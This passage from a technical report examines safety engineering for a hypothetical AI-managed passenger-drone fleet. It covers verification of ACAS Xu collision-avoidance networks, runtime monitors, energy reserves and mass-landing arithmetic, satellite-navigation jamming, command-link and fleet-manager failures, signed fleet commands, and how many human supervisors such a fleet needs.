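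A policy that trains behind a shield may not learn to avoid the mistakes the shield blocks, so the operator should keep the shield in service and record how often it changes a command. If that rate rose, the operator would know of a problem before any aircraft came too close.

### ACAS X: a table of decisions

The most thoroughly studied example of a learned controller in aviation comes from collision avoidance. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to TCAS II, which issues instructions to airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also give turn instructions.

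ACAS X did not start out as a neural network. Its designers described encounters with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A state includes the aircraft's relative positions and speeds and the last instruction. Each instruction a in state s has a score:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the last term is the score of the best instruction in that state. The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the instruction with the highest score.

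Suppose a collision scores −1 and an alert scores −0.005. If flying straight has a 1% chance of a collision and climbing has a 0.1% chance, flying straight scores −0.010 and climbing, which requires an alert, scores −0.006, so the system issues an alert to climb. If the chances are 0.3% and 0.03%, flying straight scores −0.003 and climbing scores −0.0053, so the system issues no alert. A larger penalty for alerts would reduce needless alerts but delay some necessary ones.

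The resulting tables are too large for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table of an early ACAS Xu prototype. The networks were about 1,000 times smaller than the table but did not reproduce every entry correctly.

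### Proofs and counterexamples

In 2017, researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One property was that the network commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has 300 units that are either active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex could rule out many combinations at once, but its running time still grew exponentially with the size of the network.

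Such a property concerns a single decision and does not establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network commands next. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole sequence of commands and movements in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards one second at a time from near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same height, to see whether any safe starting point led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite.

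The search assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each instruction at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. It still usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The same starting points also led to near-collisions with the original networks, without rounding.

In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder coming from behind, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°, although both values represent the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

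They proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At slightly lower speeds, they again found that the original networks led to a near-collision. The networks accept speeds down to 100 feet per second, about 110 km/h, so the EH216-S would be below their range at its cruise speed of 100 km/h.

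Bak and Tran also tried random simulation, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, the batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions, so most had none. By the rule of three, a batch with no near-collisions only gives an upper bound of about 1 in 500,000 on the rate, while the average rate was about 1 in 21 million. Bak and Tran sampled speeds and angles evenly, so these rates don't describe real traffic, but they show that a large simulation campaign can miss a fault that a systematic search finds in a minute.

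These failures occurred in a research compression of an early prototype, so they are not evidence that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe. Engineers can also correct a network's mismatches with the original table by using a Safety Net, a method that Christensen and colleagues studied, which stores the cases the network gets wrong in a small table. The software checks this table first and uses the network only if the case is not there. For simplified versions of the collision-avoidance tables, networks that were right at least 97% of the time could match every original entry when combined with such tables. The horizontal system shrank by a factor of almost 1,000, and the vertical one by a factor of more than 10.

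The match is complete only at the grid points of the original table. A real encounter usually falls between grid points, so the software needs a rule for rounding it to one of them, and engineers must check that rule too. The tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the study. Even a perfect copy of the table would reproduce any mistake in the model used to build it.

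### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) allowed tools 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on them. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) shows users of its commercial software how to check all the properties in the benchmark.

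Each of these networks has only about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million, but it was checked only for whether small changes to the pixels of a given photograph could alter its classification. Transformers, which use the same attention mechanism as the Dallas policy, remain harder to verify. The two image-recognising transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their developers made them shallow and narrow to ease verification. The language model that controlled drones in the BlueSky simulator has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition.

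Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools.

Proofs about a controller and a moving vehicle together are narrower in scope. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 such problems. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a network would bring a small four-rotor drone to a set height within 5 seconds of flight. The proof assumed that the drone started within 40 centimetres of a known position and that there was no wind.

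CORA also analysed a small vertical version of ACAS X, proving it safe in three of eight cases and finding violations in the other five. The safety property required more than 100 feet of vertical separation for the first ten seconds, when the aircraft were still at least 15 seconds from meeting, so a violation did not mean that they would collide.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. For a robot that had to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states. This could help verify a small network on each aircraft, but it is far from a proof that covers thousands of aircraft sharing a city.

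### What a proof covers

A proof holds only for the system the engineers described to the verifier. The ACAS Xu work shows that many of the assumptions behind such a proof could fail on a passenger drone.

| What the proof fixes | In the ACAS Xu studies | How it could fail in service |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft model | Turns start at once, at 1.5° or 3° per second | A gust or a failed rotor slows the turn |
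| Other aircraft | The intruder flies straight at a constant speed | The other drone is making its own avoidance manoeuvre |
| Stated property | The network commands a turn | It turns too late or the wrong way |
| Sensors | Exact positions | Jamming or a faulty sensor gives a false position |
| Operating domain | High speeds in the successful proof | The drone flies much more slowly |
| Program | A rounded version of the system | The aircraft runs the original, or a later update |

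Sensor faults can undermine runtime assurance as much as a proof. When the lidar on the two Amazon drones at Pendleton gave false heights, a monitor using the same readings would also have registered the drones as landed. ASTM's input manager can reject impossible values, but it needs a second, different sensor to catch one that is plausible but wrong.

A developer can account for model errors by proving safety for a range of conditions, such as every wind up to a stated speed. This makes the proof harder, and the monitor has to intervene earlier to cover the worst case. The operator must also keep the aircraft within that range by measuring the wind along the route and grounding flights when it is too strong.

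For a passenger fleet, it is better to try to prove the monitor and backup safe than the learned controller, because they are smaller and change less often. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risks of machine learning. It still calls for new standards and more research on monitoring in flight. An operator could save time and energy with a learned controller that cannot yet be fully verified, but only if the backup remains safe when many aircraft need it at once.

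## Planning for lost landing sites, navigation and command links

Robotaxis can stop where they are when something fails. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a system malfunction halted more than 100 Baidu robotaxis in traffic, some with passengers on board. Police reported no injuries. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, according to a summary of a Fast Company investigation by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* describes about a dozen cars stuck among crowds and closed roads, some until their batteries ran out. Tow trucks removed several.

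The operator can cancel every departure at once, but it can't switch off the passenger drones already in the air. Each of them needs a place to land before its battery runs out, or it will fall.

### Reserves and alternates for one aircraft

An aircraft should take off only if its battery covers the trip and a diversion. For a 15-minute trip, an operator might add 5 minutes to reach another vertiport, 2 minutes to wait for a pad there and 2 minutes for errors in the estimated charge. The total is 24 minutes, just within the example fleet's 25 minutes of endurance. A 30 km/h headwind would raise the total to more than 30 minutes, so the aircraft should stay on the ground.

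US rules set a fixed reserve instead. An aeroplane flying by visual rules must have enough fuel to reach its destination and fly another 30 minutes by day or 45 by night, according to eCFR's *§ 91.151 Fuel requirements for flight in VFR conditions*. The FAA first planned to apply the same reserve to powered-lift aircraft. Industry groups objected that most trips would be short and that the aircraft could land almost immediately on any flat open surface, according to Aerospace America's *Air taxi makers FAA has given us what we need*. The final rule lowered the reserve to 20 minutes, the same as for helicopters. The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2025) allows the shorter reserve only for aircraft able to land vertically along the entire route.

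Even 20 minutes would leave an aircraft in the example fleet only 5 minutes for the trip, or about 8 km at 100 km/h. The same would be true of the EH216-S if the rule applied to it, since the Vietnamese news site Soha also gives its maximum flight time as about 25 minutes. The industry's argument is reasonable for one aircraft with a car park below it, but much weaker for 2,000 aircraft over a dense city, where the car park may be full of people and has room for only a few aircraft.

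European rules require air taxis that fly over cities or carry paying passengers to be able to reach their destination or an alternative vertiport after a failure, according to AVweb's *EASA Issues First eVTOL Certification Rules*. EASA's later guidance also covers energy management and the availability of landing sites, according to AIN's *EASA Issues Innovative Air Mobility Rules Covering eVTOL* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1111* (2024) sets operating requirements for these aircraft, but only for manned ones.

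For a fleet, it is better to judge energy reserves by whether each drone can reach a free pad than by minutes of flight, because 20 minutes of charge won't help if every pad within 20 minutes is full. The energy needed also changes from flight to flight. He and colleagues describe simulations by Hagag and colleagues in which diversions, holding and vertiport closures significantly increased energy use, leading them to recommend reserves that adapt to conditions.

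Each aircraft also needs a plan for losing its command link. A simple plan is to follow the filed route while trying to reconnect, land at the booked pad, and go to a preset alternate if that pad is blocked. The traffic management service must have the same plan so that it can keep other aircraft out of the way. Predictability matters more than finding the best route, because nobody can check what the aircraft will do next while the link is down.

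### Landing 2,000 aircraft

Suppose that all 2,000 airborne aircraft have to land as soon as possible. An aircraft halfway through a 15-minute trip has 17.5 minutes of charge left if it started full. Keeping back 2.5 minutes for errors leaves 15 minutes of usable energy, and the calculation gives every aircraft that amount. If a pad can receive one aircraft every 2 minutes, then:

15 / 2 = 7.5, so each pad takes 7 aircraft

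2,000 / 7 = 285.7, so the fleet needs 286 pads

All 286 pads must be free and within reach, and ground crews must clear each one within 2 minutes. The earlier scheduling example allowed 5 minutes for an ordinary stop. At that rate, each pad can take only 3 aircraft and the fleet needs 667 pads, about as many as it needs for normal peak traffic.

| Situation | Usable time | Time per landing | Aircraft per pad | Pads needed |
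|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 15 min | 2 min | 7 | 286 |
| Pads are 5 minutes away | 10 min | 2 min | 5 | 400 |
| Crews clear pads at the ordinary pace | 15 min | 5 min | 3 | 667 |
| Storm uses up energy and slows landings | 10 min | 3 min | 3 | 667 |
| Crews can't move landed aircraft | 15 min | None after the first | 1 | 2,000 |

Parking could run out before landing pads do. At the peak, the other 3,000 aircraft are already on the ground, so the fleet needs 5,000 parking places in the right parts of the city. An operator could save money by building fewer if it expects some aircraft always to be flying, but in a mass landing, aircraft would then be left on pads that others need.

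The aircraft with the least charge should generally land first, since one near the end of its trip may have 10 minutes of charge left while one that has just taken off has almost 25. Research on ordering arrivals goes back to at least 2018, when Pradeep and Wei published a heuristic for on-demand air taxis. *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM* (2026) cites that heuristic and later work.

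### Storms and closed districts

A storm increases the number of pads a fleet needs, because headwinds use up energy and gusts slow landings. With 10 minutes of usable energy and 3 minutes per landing, the fleet needs 667 open pads. If the storm also closes a quarter of the city's pads, the city must have about 890 before it arrives.

When a single district closes, the city may have enough pads in total but too few nearby. Suppose a large fire closes a district while 600 aircraft are over it or heading for it. The nearest 60 pads outside the district are 5 minutes away, which leaves 10 minutes for landing. Each pad can take 5 aircraft in that time, so 300 land and 300 run out of energy, even if hundreds of pads are empty on the far side of the city. The operator would have needed 120 pads near the district, so it has to do the calculation for each area and not just for the whole city.

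### Tying departures to free pads

The operator can prevent the shortage by limiting the number of aircraft in the air:

aircraft in the air ≤ free pads within reach × landings per pad

The number of aircraft in the air should not exceed the number of usable pads multiplied by the number of aircraft each pad can take before the batteries run out. If a coming storm will leave 200 usable pads that can take 3 aircraft each, the limit is 600. At the peak, about 133 aircraft land each minute, so if all departures stop, the number in the air falls from 2,000 to 600 in about 10.5 minutes. The operator must stop departures at least 11 minutes before the storm arrives, and earlier if the forecast might be wrong.

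A fire can close pads without such warning, so the limit must always allow for sudden closures. With 286 pads and an allowance for losing any quarter of them, the limit is about 1,500 aircraft instead of 2,000. Giving up a quarter of peak traffic is expensive, but keeping the limit at 2,000 would require about 380 pads in total.

Sharing spare capacity reduces the number of landing places that must be held in reserve. Suppose 20 vertiports each have 100 aircraft on the way. Reserving a separate alternate place for every aircraft would take 2,000 places. If only one vertiport can close at a time, the other 19 need just 100 spare places between them, or 6 each, provided the diverted aircraft can reach them all. If two can close together, the remaining 18 need 12 each. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how many vertiports one storm or power cut could close.

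### Published methods for vertiport closures

In *Safe Schedule Verification for Urban Air Mobility Networks with Node Closures*, Wei, Nilsson and Coogan (2022) worked out how to check, before any aircraft leaves, whether a schedule stays safe if a vertiport closes. As in their earlier scheduling method, landing spots are limited and each flight time has a minimum and a maximum. Every link between vertiports has a list of backup vertiports. If a vertiport closes, flights routed through it that have not departed are cancelled. Those already flying towards it go to a backup and stay there, while those bound for an earlier stop land and stay at that stop.

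A schedule passes if every aircraft still gets a landing spot no matter which vertiport closes, when it closes, or how long the flights take within their bounds. The software needs to check only the moments when the number of aircraft in some part of the network could change. At each of these moments it solves a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Linear programs can give fractional answers, such as sending half an aircraft to each of two vertiports, but Wei and colleagues proved that whenever this one has a solution, it also has one in whole aircraft.

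They tested the method on a network of seven vertiports with 20 flights. If one vertiport closed at time 40 (in the model's arbitrary units), the aircraft heading for it could not all land. Raising a neighbouring vertiport's capacity from 4 spots to 8 solved the problem, whatever time the first one closed. On a higher-capacity version of the network, the software checked 1,000 flights in under 50 seconds. Its running time grows with the square of the number of flights, so 2,000 might take about three minutes. That is fast enough to check a timetable but too slow to check each departure from scratch.

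The method handles only one closure at a time, so it doesn't cover most storms. It also doesn't model the battery, so engineers must list only backups that an aircraft can reach on its remaining charge. If a schedule fails the check, a weaker test shows whether it could be safe with favourable flight times. If so, more predictable flights might be enough to make it safe; otherwise, the operator needs a new schedule.

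The optimisation model in *Throughput Maximizing Takeoff Scheduling for eVTOL Vehicles in On-Demand Urban Air Mobility* limits the number of landings at each vertiport in any short period and keeps each battery above a minimum charge. *Graph Learning-based Fleet Scheduling for Urban Air Mobility under Operational Constraints* (2024) gives each route up to a 5% chance of closing on a given day. A scheduler for a real city would also need data on which routes are likely to close at the same time.

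*We, Vertiport 6, are temporarily closed* (2023) describes a simpler procedure, in which every aircraft heading for a closed vertiport goes to one alternate chosen in advance from records of its congestion and capacity. This procedure is fast and easy to check, but the alternate may be full when it is needed. *Risk-aware Urban Air Mobility Network Design with Overflow Redundancy* (2023) proposes building a few small backup vertiports for overflow and emergencies. These sites would help a large fleet most if operators kept them empty, which may be hard to justify when passengers are waiting.

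*Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) describes a diversion demonstrated with real hardware in a quarter-scale model of part of Hamburg, built from shipping containers. The aircraft reported a person on its landing pad, and the vertiport manager closed the pad. The fleet manager then activated an alternative plan, a second site accepted the request, and the aircraft landed there. The messages worked in the right order, but the demonstration involved only one aircraft with a free alternate site, so it did not test the process with hundreds of aircraft competing for the same sites.

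### Jammed or false satellite positions

Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give a wrong position or time. Both are now common in aviation. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites an estimate that about 900 flights a day are affected. The airline association IATA (2026) found that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025 and reports of spoofing by 193%. In Latvia, reported cases of interference rose from 26 in 2022 to 1,276 in 2025, then fell slightly in early 2026, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

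These counts mostly come from airliners flying near conflict zones, so they can't give a rate for drones over a city far from any war. Low-flying drones are often below the horizon of a distant military jammer, but a small transmitter nearby can still affect them, even by accident. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a truck driver who accidentally interfered with a system at Newark Airport in 2012 and spoofing around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. GAO found that the FAA lacks the tools to detect interference as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it.

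Airliners cope because they have other ways to navigate, including radar, ground transmitters and inertial sensors, which work out a position from measured acceleration and rotation. A drone without satellite navigation can still stay level, hold its height and follow its route for a while. But small inertial sensors drift quickly. If one measures acceleration wrongly by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is:

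½ × 0.01 × t²

The drift reaches 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. In just under three minutes it reaches 150 metres, the gap between the parallel lanes in the earlier example. The drone therefore needs something to correct the drift, such as cameras that recognise the ground or radio beacons at the vertiports. Cameras fail in fog, so a fleet that flies in poor visibility needs the beacons as well.

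Spoofing is harder to handle than jamming because the receiver may appear to work normally. Software can reject a position that jumps by a kilometre, but a slow drift can look like wind or sensor error, so the aircraft has to check the satellite position against an independent source. False signals can also disrupt other equipment. Hunt describes airliners whose clocks, weather radar and ground-proximity warnings went wrong, and a pilots' representative who fears that crews will stop trusting the warnings. In a drone fleet, a false position would reach every nearby aircraft that uses it to keep its distance, and a false time could make landing slots overlap. Neighbouring aircraft need to measure the distance between them directly, for instance by radar, and the fleet needs a clock that can keep time without satellites for at least a full flight.

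If interference affects the whole city, the operator should stop departures and land the aircraft already flying. These aircraft will need more space between them because their positions are less certain, and the wider spacing will slow the landings.

### Loss of the command link

An aircraft that loses its command link can still fly its plan, avoid other aircraft with its own sensors and land, but it can't receive a new route and supervisors can't take over. The obvious backup is a second link that shares as little as possible with the first, such as a satellite link or a dedicated radio alongside the mobile network. Using two mobile operators may be a poor choice if they share masts or power supplies.

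Lost-link plans that are safe for one aircraft can conflict when a mobile network fails across a city. If 2,000 drones all turned back to their starting points, they would fly through traffic that nobody had planned for, and many of their old pads would be occupied. Continuing to the destination is usually better, because strategic deconfliction has already cleared those routes and the pads are booked. If departures stopped as soon as the link failed, most aircraft would land within 15 minutes.

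The remaining danger is that a pad closes while an aircraft can't be told. Each vertiport should have a short-range radio or light signal that shows whether a pad is free, and the aircraft should check the pad with its own sensors before it descends. Its lost-link plan should also include a reserved place at an alternate landing site. Vertiports would need their own wired connections to keep these reservations consistent if the network failed.

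### Loss of the fleet manager

If the fleet manager stops, aircraft can finish the flights they have started, as long as each one stores its full plan and pad bookings on board. But the fleet manager can no longer assign a new pad to an aircraft whose pad has closed, and supervisors can't do that by hand for hundreds of aircraft.

The backup can be much simpler than the main program. Each vertiport could run a small program that gives the next free pad to the arriving aircraft with the least charge and sends aircraft to a neighbouring vertiport when it has no room for them. This program needs no passenger bookings, prices or charging plans. Different engineers should write it, so that the main program and the backup are less likely to share a mistake, as they did in the British flight-plan outage.

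Departures should stop automatically if the fleet manager fails. One way to do this is to require a fresh release from it just before each take-off, so that aircraft stay on the ground if no release arrives. When the fleet manager restarts, it should request current positions and bookings from the aircraft and the vertiports. If it used the list it had before the failure, it could assign a new arrival to an occupied pad.

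### Who may command the fleet

A fleet manager that is still running but sends harmful commands is more dangerous than one that has stopped. An operator needs central authority to redirect hundreds of aircraft around a storm, but anyone who gains that authority can send those aircraft to the wrong place. Harmful commands might come from an intruder, an employee or a faulty program. Aircraft can't tell these sources apart, so the defences should work against all of them.

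Digital signatures let an aircraft confirm who sent a command and that nobody changed it on the way. A time stamp and a sequence number let it reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again. But a signature from a stolen account is still valid, so aircraft also need to check the content of commands and refuse some no matter who signed them.

| Command | What the aircraft should do |
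|---|---|
| Stop the motors in flight | Refuse, whatever the source |
| Fly beyond the range of the battery | Refuse and report the remaining range |
| Enter a route too close to buildings or other traffic | Refuse, using its own map and sensors |
| Turn off collision avoidance or the safety monitor | Refuse in flight |
| Install new software | Accept only on the ground, with a separate approval |
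| Land now | Accept, but choose a safe surface and keep clear of other aircraft |

The program that makes these checks should be kept with the verified monitor and backup, where the fleet manager cannot alter it. It must not refuse too many commands. If a city needed to clear its airspace for a rescue helicopter, an aircraft that rejected every unexpected route would get in the way. The program should be strictest about commands that have no legitimate use in flight.

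False information can get around these checks. If someone falsely marks every pad in a district as closed, each diversion that follows may be a valid command. Each vertiport should report its own closures under its own credentials, and the fleet manager should treat many simultaneous closures as suspect until a second source confirms them. Waiting for confirmation delays the response when the closures are real, so the operator should stop departures in the meantime, which is safe in either case.

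Separate credentials limit what one stolen account can do. The person who changes routes should not be able to approve software, and the key for one aircraft should not work on any other. A command to the whole fleet could require two people using different devices. The operator could also send such commands in batches and stop if the first aircraft respond badly. If each batch covered 50 aircraft and batches went out every 10 seconds, the last of 2,000 aircraft would get the command after six and a half minutes. That delay is acceptable for a route update but uses almost half of the 15 minutes available for a mass landing. Emergency landings therefore need a faster path, with tighter limits on what the command can contain.

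### Security rules

In the United States, the FAA checks the cybersecurity of aircraft electronics during certification, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security programmes of airports and aircraft operators, according to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*. An AI system that manages a fleet from a data centre does not fit neatly into either agency's area of responsibility.

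A GAO audit found that the FAA's certification process for aircraft electronics generally follows accepted practice, according to AVweb's *Federal Audit Finds Gaps In Aviation Cybersecurity Oversight*. But GAO rated the agency's work on monitoring its own networks and controlling users with far-reaching access as only partly done. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the TSA had not defined its cybersecurity responsibilities. The weaknesses found in reported aviation incidents were often basic, such as default passwords and poorly separated networks.

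Since February 2026, the European Union's Part-IS rules have required airlines and providers of air traffic and drone traffic services to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety, and to report incidents. This suits a fleet better than certifying the aircraft alone, because the rules also cover staff accounts and data centres. A regulator would still need to examine the fleet manager's power to command many aircraft at once, and could require the operator to include misuse of that power in its hazard analysis, alongside failed rotors and double-booked landing pads.

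## Deciding how many people must supervise the fleet

Some of these safeguards need people, for instance to approve a command to the whole fleet or to decide whether a wave of pad closures is real. The supervision ratio is the number of aircraft that one person supervises at a time. A higher ratio lowers the cost of each flight, so companies have a reason to raise it. Nobody has measured a safe ratio for a city-wide passenger-drone service, and the ratios published for other vehicles and for simulations range from 3 to more than 40.

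### What a supervisor can do in time

A supervisor can approve a plan the software proposes, send an aircraft to another pad, order it to land, and talk to air traffic controllers and passengers. These tasks take from a few seconds to several minutes. Two drones flying straight at each other from 670 metres apart meet in 10 seconds, and a supervisor who was looking at a different aircraft would spend most of that time noticing the alarm and working out what was happening. A rotor failure can leave less than a second to respond. The onboard software therefore still has to handle both imminent collisions and rotor failures.

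The radio link accounts for little of the delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between the company's robotaxis and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The two drones would get 17 metres closer to each other in 250 milliseconds.

A remote pilot steers continuously and can fly only one aircraft at a time, while a supervisor sets a goal and leaves the steering to the software. Robotaxi companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Motional's staff approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another path, according to a company letter published by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, who investigated remote assistance in 2026. Tesla's staff can take over and drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. EHang's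 command centre can also take remote control of an EH216-S passenger drone. Whoever takes control stops supervising the other aircraft, so a colleague has to supervise them instead.

Staffing needs depend on whether supervisors watch their vehicles constantly or only answer requests. Waymo's agents answer requests, so its staffing figures don't apply to a service in which people have to spot problems themselves.

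Human advice can also be wrong. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

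fan-out = time a vehicle can be left alone / time each intervention takes + 1

If each aircraft can fly for 9 minutes without help and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the supervisor can help three others before the first needs attention again. The fan-out, or number of aircraft one person can supervise, is therefore 9/3 + 1 = 4.

Suppose each aircraft in the example fleet needs 3 minutes of help in every 10 hours of flight. It can be left alone for the other 597 minutes, so the fan-out is 597/3 + 1 = 200. With 2,000 aircraft airborne, 10 supervisors would be busy on average.

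Ten would not be enough, because requests sometimes arrive together and the formula treats each one as if it arrived just when the previous one ended. The table instead uses a standard queueing formula, with requests arriving at random and taking 3 minutes on average, though some take much longer.

| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
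| 10 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 2 minutes |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 40 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 0.4% | Under 1 second |

Switching attention takes time too. Before helping an aircraft, a supervisor has to find out where it is, how much charge it has and what is flying nearby. If that takes a minute, each request takes 4 minutes instead of 3, and an average of 13.3 supervisors are busy instead of 10. In the small example, the fan-out drops from 4 to 3.25, so the supervisor can handle only three aircraft.

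Interruptions make it harder for supervisors to keep track of the rest of the fleet. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) describes an experiment in which students watched up to three videos of vehicles. Interrupted students understood the situation less well, although their perception of individual details was not significantly worse. The paper also cites research suggesting that performance drops significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time. To stay under that limit, the example fleet would need 15 supervisors, or 20 if each request takes the extra minute.

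Supervisors can also have too little to do, and bored people stop paying attention. If better software cut requests to one per aircraft every 1,000 hours, the fleet would make two an hour at its peak. Each of 20 supervisors would get one every 10 hours, and many would work a full shift without any. The fan-out formula would give a very high ratio of aircraft to supervisors, even though the supervisors would be losing practice. Operators could limit these effects with short shifts and simulated emergencies. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, gives its remote staff a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

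### What experiments and approvals have established

The study closest to a passenger service is a simulation that Wisk and NASA completed this year (Wisk, 2026). One Wisk supervisor oversaw three simulated aircraft on instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in California, about 65 km apart. Engineers connected Wisk's laboratory to NASA's full-scale control-tower simulator, where air traffic controllers handled the flights alongside ordinary traffic, using their existing tools and procedures. According to the reporter Paul Brinkmann, the work took four days, NASA supplied the controllers, and supervisors faced missed approaches, landings at alternate sites and sometimes more than one emergency at once.

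The teams measured how quickly people responded to messages, how long tasks took, how well supervisors understood the situation, and how heavy their workload was on two standard rating scales. Wisk considers the results evidence that one person can feasibly supervise three aircraft. But its announcement doesn't give the scores or the number of participants, and the company declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. Wisk also reports no comparison with supervising one aircraft or five, so outsiders can't judge how close three is to the limit.

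The study that Daleo (2026) describes in *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* was a simulation. No aircraft flew, though someone who saw only the headline could easily think one had. According to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026), Wisk gave no date for repeating the work with real aircraft.

Researchers at NASA's Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology presented less encouraging results in January. In their simulations, each supervisor oversaw several aircraft, and the supervisors reported that they could deal with only one problem at a time. Shown still pictures of a display with 10 aircraft, the supervisors expected their attention to suffer significantly. The researchers concluded that going from 4 aircraft to 10 would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display. A consultant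 quoted by Aerospace America took this to mean that more than 4 aircraft would be a problem. The evidence for that limit is thin because it comes from opinions about pictures, not measured performance. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, cautioned that the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on what the supervisor has to do.

Julie Adams of Oregon State University studied pilots overseeing the delivery company Wing's drones from 10 to 24 launch sites. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that neither the number of sites nor the number of drones in the air made much difference to workload, but the amount of communication did. When two crewed aircraft came near the drones, the pilots' workload was at its lowest, but their awareness of the situation fell. A low workload score therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor knows what is going on, so the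 air taxi developer Wisk would need to publish measures of both workload and awareness. Supervisors of passenger drones would also have to communicate more than those of parcel drones, because they would talk to passengers as well as controllers.

Adams presented these results to a NASA-sponsored working group on multi-aircraft operations, whose meetings the research company Aptima organises. The group set out to find the smallest number of people who could safely oversee a growing fleet. Aptima (2026) reports that this number also depends on nearby traffic, the size of the area and the person's role. One subgroup is building simulations of when people have to step in, which an operator could run thousands of times before applying for FAA approval. Another is working on how remote crews share tasks and hand aircraft to each other. Langley's procedure is to hand an aircraft in trouble to someone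 who can concentrate on it, which requires a free colleague for each such aircraft.

The FAA already allows one pilot to oversee four small drones in some operations. Las Vegas police received the first of the recent approvals in September 2025, the New York Power Authority received a similar one in January 2026, and 12 more public safety agencies followed, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones. These drones typically fly below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft are rare. They can release a parachute after losing control, and the pilot can pause or recall all four with one click. Flying passengers over a city is much harder, so these approvals are weak evidence that one pilot could safely oversee four passenger drones.

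The table applies these ratios to the example fleet. The figure for Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, comes from a study that Chancey and Politowicz cite.

| Basis for the ratio | Vehicles per person | Supervisors for the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Wisk and NASA simulation | 3 | 667 |
| US approvals for small drones | 4 | 500 |
| Zipline delivery drones | 24 | 84 |
| Waymo robotaxis, whole fleet | 43 | 117, for all 5,000 aircraft |
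| Fan-out with 3 minutes of help every 10 hours | 200 | 10 |

### When 600 aircraft ask together

Suppose the operator employs 20 supervisors at a time, enough for ordinary traffic, and one event makes 600 aircraft ask for help together. This is as many requests as the fleet normally makes in three hours. The time needed to answer them is:

600 × 3 / 20 = 90 minutes

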